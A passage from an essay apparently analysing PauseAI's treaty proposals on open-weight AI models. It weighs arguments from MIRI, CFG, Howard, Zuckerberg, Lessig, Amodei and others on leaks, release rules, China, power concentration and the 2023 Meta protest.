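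His argument is strong as long as both conditions hold. A released model that could do much of the work of AI research would weaken both, because people could use it to look for algorithms that need fewer chips. MIRI researchers worry about this. The dispute is then about when open-weight models will be able to do that much AI research.

A pause would also leave companies holding the weights of powerful closed models, which they would have to guard until it ended. Researchers at MIRI think a pause could last decades. If, for illustration, a company had a 2% chance of losing a model's weights each year, it would have about a 33% chance of losing them within 20 years. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that cites PauseAI's proposal, recommends a treaty with audits of both models and information security. PauseAI's own argument about leaks is a strong reason to include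 security audits.

### Rules aimed at release itself

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed the kind of clause that PauseAI's treaty lacks. Before the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* asked governments to prohibit open-sourcing any model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more. The threshold was meant to mark the point beyond which nobody knew how capable or safe a model was. Governments would raise it if models above it turned out to be safe, and lower it as algorithms and hardware improved.

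A compute limit like this is easy to apply, because an inspector needs only an estimate of the computing effort. But it would not have covered DeepSeek-R1. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* reported that an updated R1 did better on combined tests of general ability than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Those tests don't measure weapons risk directly, but the comparison suggests that a compute limit alone can miss models worth examining.

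By then CFG had moved to a tiered approach, in which a developer may open a model as far as it can show that this is safe. Existing models could stay public if they met a credible standard. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was still valuable to science, only credentialed researchers would get the weights, much as medical databases give access only to approved users. Others could work with a model in a protected environment without getting the weights. CFG accepts that some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

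This is more precise than PauseAI's approval for deployment, and it would leave more models open. Its weakness is the arrangement for researchers, since Llama leaked from a similar one. CFG suggests security standards for approved users, which would help, but one careless or dishonest user could still make the release permanent. For the most dangerous models, the protected environment is safer.

The tiered approach also needs someone to decide what counts as safe. CFG would leave much of that to government AI safety institutes, though it notes that they have different priorities and no common standard. The international agency PauseAI proposes would face the same difficulty with every approval.

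### Whether China would agree

PauseAI calls China's involvement crucial and rejects the view that China would never pause. China would have more to give up on open weights than most countries, because its companies make most of the leading open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them.

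In 2025, *Beyond the Binary* found that Alibaba and DeepSeek were mainly releasing open-weight models and that more capable ones were planned. It left open whether the Chinese government might later restrict such releases to protect the country's strategic interests.

Such restrictions could keep a dangerous model from being published, as PauseAI wants. But Chinese officials would make the decisions themselves, in China's interest, and a government that withholds models for strategic reasons might be no more willing to let an international agency decide.

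American support is uncertain too. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, because it would otherwise leave the global market to China. That is a case for releasing more models, though with better safeguards.

MIRI's draft tries to win over Washington and Beijing by giving each a veto over the treaty's technical body. PauseAI wants a process that no single country can block, though this would give the two governments less reason to join. PauseAI thinks economic sanctions may be enough against countries that refuse to comply, with military intervention in extreme cases. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likewise allows sanctions and, if those fail, narrow cyber and military operations against facilities that are developing superintelligence. These measures could stop a training run in a data centre, but they would come too late if a company had already published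 the model's weights.

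## Whether open weights spread power or spread danger

Under PauseAI's treaty, an international agency would decide which new models the public may have. Many supporters of open weights fear this kind of control more than they fear the models. They worry that a few companies, or the officials who license them, will control a technology that everyone else depends on.

### The case for giving everyone the model

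Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He published it two months after Meindertsma founded PauseAI, but was responding to other people's proposals for licensing the development of powerful models.

Howard argues that nobody can build a general-purpose tool that is incapable of harm, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore deny the public the model itself and let them use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The company's staff still have the full model, and their lead grows because they can retrain it, study it and use it to build the next one. Everyone else who wants power then has a reason to get the full model through theft, bribery or blackmail, or to spend the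 roughly $100 million that Howard thought it would cost to train one. He fears that only the very rich and the unscrupulous would end up with the technology, and that they could become more powerful than any state.

He is just as wary of the licensing board, which could itself become the most powerful group in the world. The same objection applies to the agency PauseAI proposes.

Howard would rather regulate how people use AI, secure sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and support open-source models. He argues that most people aren't criminals, so most would use the models to create and protect.

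Howard argued in his essay that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That argument is weaker now that companies use their models to develop new ones. Willison (2026) writes in *Open letters about AI development* that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own tool, Claude Code. Using models this way makes it harder to separate development from use, though it also strengthens Howard's worry that the companies with full access will pull further ahead.

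Much of the industry backed open weights on 24 July 2026 in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Kimi K3 prompted the letter by approaching American models' performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the 25 original signatories. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 organisations, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

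The signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or a small business build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task, while keeping control of its data and avoiding being locked into one supplier. They admit that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, but reply that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, perhaps without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They add that more people can look for flaws in an open model, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

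Besides opposing premature restrictions, the letter asks the US government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. It also asks officials not to restrict distillation (training one model on another's output) just because some companies do it unlawfully. This request matters for competition because distillation is one of the cheapest ways for a smaller company to catch up.

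Most of the signatories have something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and many of the others would rather not pay a closed laboratory's prices. That doesn't make their arguments wrong. Google and OpenAI also signed, even though *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) notes that they still depend on selling closed models. But they gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing weights.

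Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the Sources podcast in September that he was "much more worried about a small number of labs or people having control", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. His answer to AI that can break into computers is to give everyone an AI that can secure their own. He also thought it dangerous that some labs train more advanced models and don't release them.

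Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta also does closed work. The Next Web noted that Meta had released Muse Spark as a closed model in April, and that Zuckerberg was promoting a product that runs on Meta's service. Such a product lets many people use an AI but leaves Meta in control of it, which is the arrangement Howard warned about.

### How much power a download gives

Releasing model weights may spread less power than supporters hope. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, doubts that the virtues of open-source software carry over neatly to AI. In remarks published by the AI Now Institute (2026), she calls the claim that they do "narrative arbitrage", meaning that AI companies borrow a reputation that open-source software earned. She still sees uses for open models, such as in a factory that must keep its data confidential.

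How much power open weights give someone depends in large part on chips. A small firm and a giant can download the same weights, but the giant can run thousands of copies while the small firm struggles to run one. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that in 2016, people worried that anyone with a leaked algorithm could become their own frontier laboratory. Training now takes so much computing power, he argues, that most people with an open-weight model can use it but can't build a better one.

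Alexander nevertheless takes the argument about freedom seriously. He thinks open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and that without them people may become "corporate serfs". This is a good reason to value open weights even if they don't make everyone equal. A company that can run its own model can switch to it if a supplier raises prices or cuts off access.

### Meindertsma's reply

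Meindertsma agrees with Howard that weights leak, and with Zuckerberg that a model can be dangerous even if its developer never releases it. Howard and Zuckerberg conclude that more people should have powerful models, while Meindertsma concludes that companies should stop training them.

His warning about a world with many superintelligences, which he gave to Clearer Thinking, was a reply to the accelerationists' argument about sharing power. It runs as follows:

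1. Somebody would use their AI to seize territory, say, or to disable other people's AIs.
2. The others would have to respond, so a world with many superintelligences would be extremely unstable.
3. That world would probably collapse quickly into one with a single superintelligence, after a period of chaos.
4. People who want to share power should therefore support a pause until society knows how to distribute it.

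The first step is plausible with enough owners. If each owner independently has a 0.1% chance per year of trying to seize control, the chance that at least one tries in a given year is about 1% with ten owners and about 63% with a thousand. With a million, an attempt is practically certain.

But attempts can fail. The world has had many armed states for centuries, and none has conquered all the others. If everyone had the same AI, an attacker would face many defenders using it too. Meindertsma's third step therefore depends on the attacker having some other advantage, such as a weapon that works faster than anyone can respond or far more chips. If the advantage were chips, the winner would probably be a government or a giant company, so publishing the weights would not have protected people from concentrated power.

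Greenberg suggested, as an exception, that a world where everyone has a superintelligence might be stable if people knew how to limit the AIs so that they couldn't cause harm. Meindertsma agreed. But anyone who has open weights can remove such limits, so for now the exception would apply more easily to closed models.

None of this is an argument against today's open-weight models. People have downloaded them millions of times, and no one has gained anything like the power Meindertsma has in mind. The case against releasing current models has to rest on misuse, chiefly hacking and biological weapons, and on how quickly defenders can respond. His reply would apply to open weights in general only if companies kept publishing them until they reached superintelligence.

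### Whether the closed laboratories would benefit

A ban on open weights alone would help the companies that sell closed models. Amodei says a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would do the same, though he denies that protecting Anthropic is his aim. The White House adviser David Sacks has accused the company of using safety to defend its business. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, restrictions would push startups towards a few closed services, and the companies calling for restrictions would set the prices.

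This accusation fits PauseAI poorly, because the group's main demand would stop the closed laboratories from training their next models. Its website lists protests at Google DeepMind, including one over promises the company had allegedly broken, and a protest at OpenAI in San Francisco in February 2024. In his Clearer Thinking interview, Meindertsma appealed to Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI and DeepMind, to support a pause.

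The closed laboratories could still benefit from PauseAI's proposals, whatever its intentions. A government might adopt the ban on releasing dangerous models but ignore the pause, since the ban would cost powerful American companies much less. PauseAI expects politicians to compromise and warns that a partial pause, such as one in a single country or a poorly enforced international one, could be worse than none. A release ban without limits on training should be added to these examples.

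Even a full pause would leave the leading companies with an advantage. They could probably keep selling the models they already had, while newcomers could not legally train equally capable ones. But the pause would stop the leaders from using those models to train better ones, which is how Howard expected their lead to grow. Whether the pause would reduce their power depends on which effect is larger.

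Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, thinks open weights could slow the race. In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), he asks Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Competitors could then copy a new model on the day it came out, so being first would presumably be less profitable. But Gold exempts internal models, which would give companies a strong reason to keep their best ones to themselves. Zuckerberg called this practice dangerous. The law would also make it impossible to withdraw a model that turned out to be harmful.

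### One developer for the whole world

If many superintelligences would be unstable, a single one might seem safer. The campaign group ControlAI has promoted such a plan, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would give one international organisation the sole right to develop more capable frontier models.

Meindertsma raised the plan himself in 2024, telling Clearer Thinking that it would "probably" lead to "a way safer world". He understood the objection that the organisation would have "all the power in the world" if it built superintelligence. He still preferred it to a company, as long as it was under democratic control.

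PauseAI, however, says on its website that it does not propose centralising AI development in one organisation. It argues that centralisation would make development easier to control but would also create a single point of failure that "human greed and stupidity" could exploit. The signatories of the July letter use the same phrase, "single point of failure", to argue against closed models.

The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because someone could think MAGIC better than a race between companies and still not want to commit to it now. Meindertsma was comparing MAGIC with such a race, and he didn't say PauseAI should campaign for it. PauseAI wants countries to discuss a joint project only after they have agreed on a pause and stopped racing.

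Meindertsma thinks that many superintelligences would fight until one was left, and PauseAI thinks that one organisation in charge would be a single point of failure. A pause gives people time to look for a third arrangement, but neither says what it would be. "Democratic control" is the nearest thing to an answer, but Meindertsma doesn't explain how voters would restrain an organisation more powerful than every government.

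### Divisions on both sides

Lawrence Lessig is among the well-known defenders of openness who are afraid of open weights. He founded Creative Commons, whose licences let authors share their work freely, and served on the board of the Free Software Foundation. "You basically have a bomb that you're making available for free", he said in about 2024, according to Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*. He rejected the comparison with open-source software, pointing out that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country nuclear bombs.

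The analogy fits engineered viruses better than software flaws, which an AI can also help to fix.

Lessig was talking mostly about the future, because he thought the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk. He also thought open models were the only way for developing countries to get access to AI. He wanted chips with kill switches and safeguards that users can't remove, and said he might stop worrying if these existed.

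Anthropic is the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the July letter, but it doesn't want a ban either. In a statement Anthropic published three days later, Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disputed the claims about safety. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he considers open weights irrelevant to that risk because the most dangerous model might be one a government trains in secret. He wants tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

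Alexander found Amodei's position ambiguous. Amodei praises open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, according to Astral Codex Ten. If developers are not allowed to release a model that fails its safety test, Amodei's policy could soon keep the best open-weight models off the market without banning open weights outright.

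People inside the companies are divided too. On 28 July, four days after the date of the open-weights letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Willison lists Amodei and Jakub Pachocki among the signatories. Pachocki is the chief scientist of OpenAI, which had just signed the letter defending open weights. A person can consistently support both open weights and the means to slow development, since the first concerns who may use the models and the second concerns how fast the frontier moves. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, is unimpressed by the industry's letters on both subjects and thinks they point towards the same future.

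### The protest at Meta

Holly Elmore, who now directs PauseAI US, organised a protest against open weights outside Meta's San Francisco offices on 29 September 2023. In her call to join, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (2023), she demanded that Meta stop releasing its weights, take the risks of AI seriously and accept responsibility for the harm its models cause. She told the press that AI needed to be regulated like medicines and aircraft, so that it would be safe before release, according to insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023).

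Meta had made her case easier by releasing a version of Llama 2 with no safety training, so nobody had to remove its safeguards. Others argued that only an open approach could make AI trustworthy, according to IEEE Spectrum's coverage, excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*.

Several sympathisers didn't consider the Llama models of 2023 dangerous and urged Elmore to protest instead against Meta's policy of releasing weights, because of what future models might do. One worried that if campaigners called harmless models unsafe, nobody would believe later warnings. Another pointed out that a protest against Meta would make the developers of more advanced closed models look better. Elmore replied that current models were already unsafe because of how people could use them, and that future releases would be worse.

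Her critics were right that false alarms could make people less likely to believe later warnings. But her main point, that nobody can take back a release, didn't depend on Llama 2 being dangerous, and she had a practical reason to object before Meta had a more capable model to publish.

The protest's link to PauseAI is weak. In the press notice, insideHPC describes the protesters only as "concerned citizens", and Elmore's call doesn't mention PauseAI either. PauseAI's website index lists pages for many early protests but not this one. Elmore's later position connects the protest with PauseAI US, but that doesn't make it an action by the global organisation or by Meindertsma.

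Elmore treated the protest as an experiment. Beforehand, she said the message about irreversible proliferation was proving harder to explain than she had expected, even to knowledgeable people, and that she would probably devote her next several events to a pause. She argued that people can support a pause for many reasons, whereas objecting to the release of weights requires following a longer chain of reasoning.

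PauseAI does not appear to have published a reply to the July 2026 letter. Its silence resembles that of most AI safety organisations, which Astral Codex Ten described in August as quietly neutral on open weights. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, recommends this restraint. He argues that the coalition behind open weights is strong and sincere, and that safety advocates who tried to ban open-weight models in advance would use up all their political influence and still lose.
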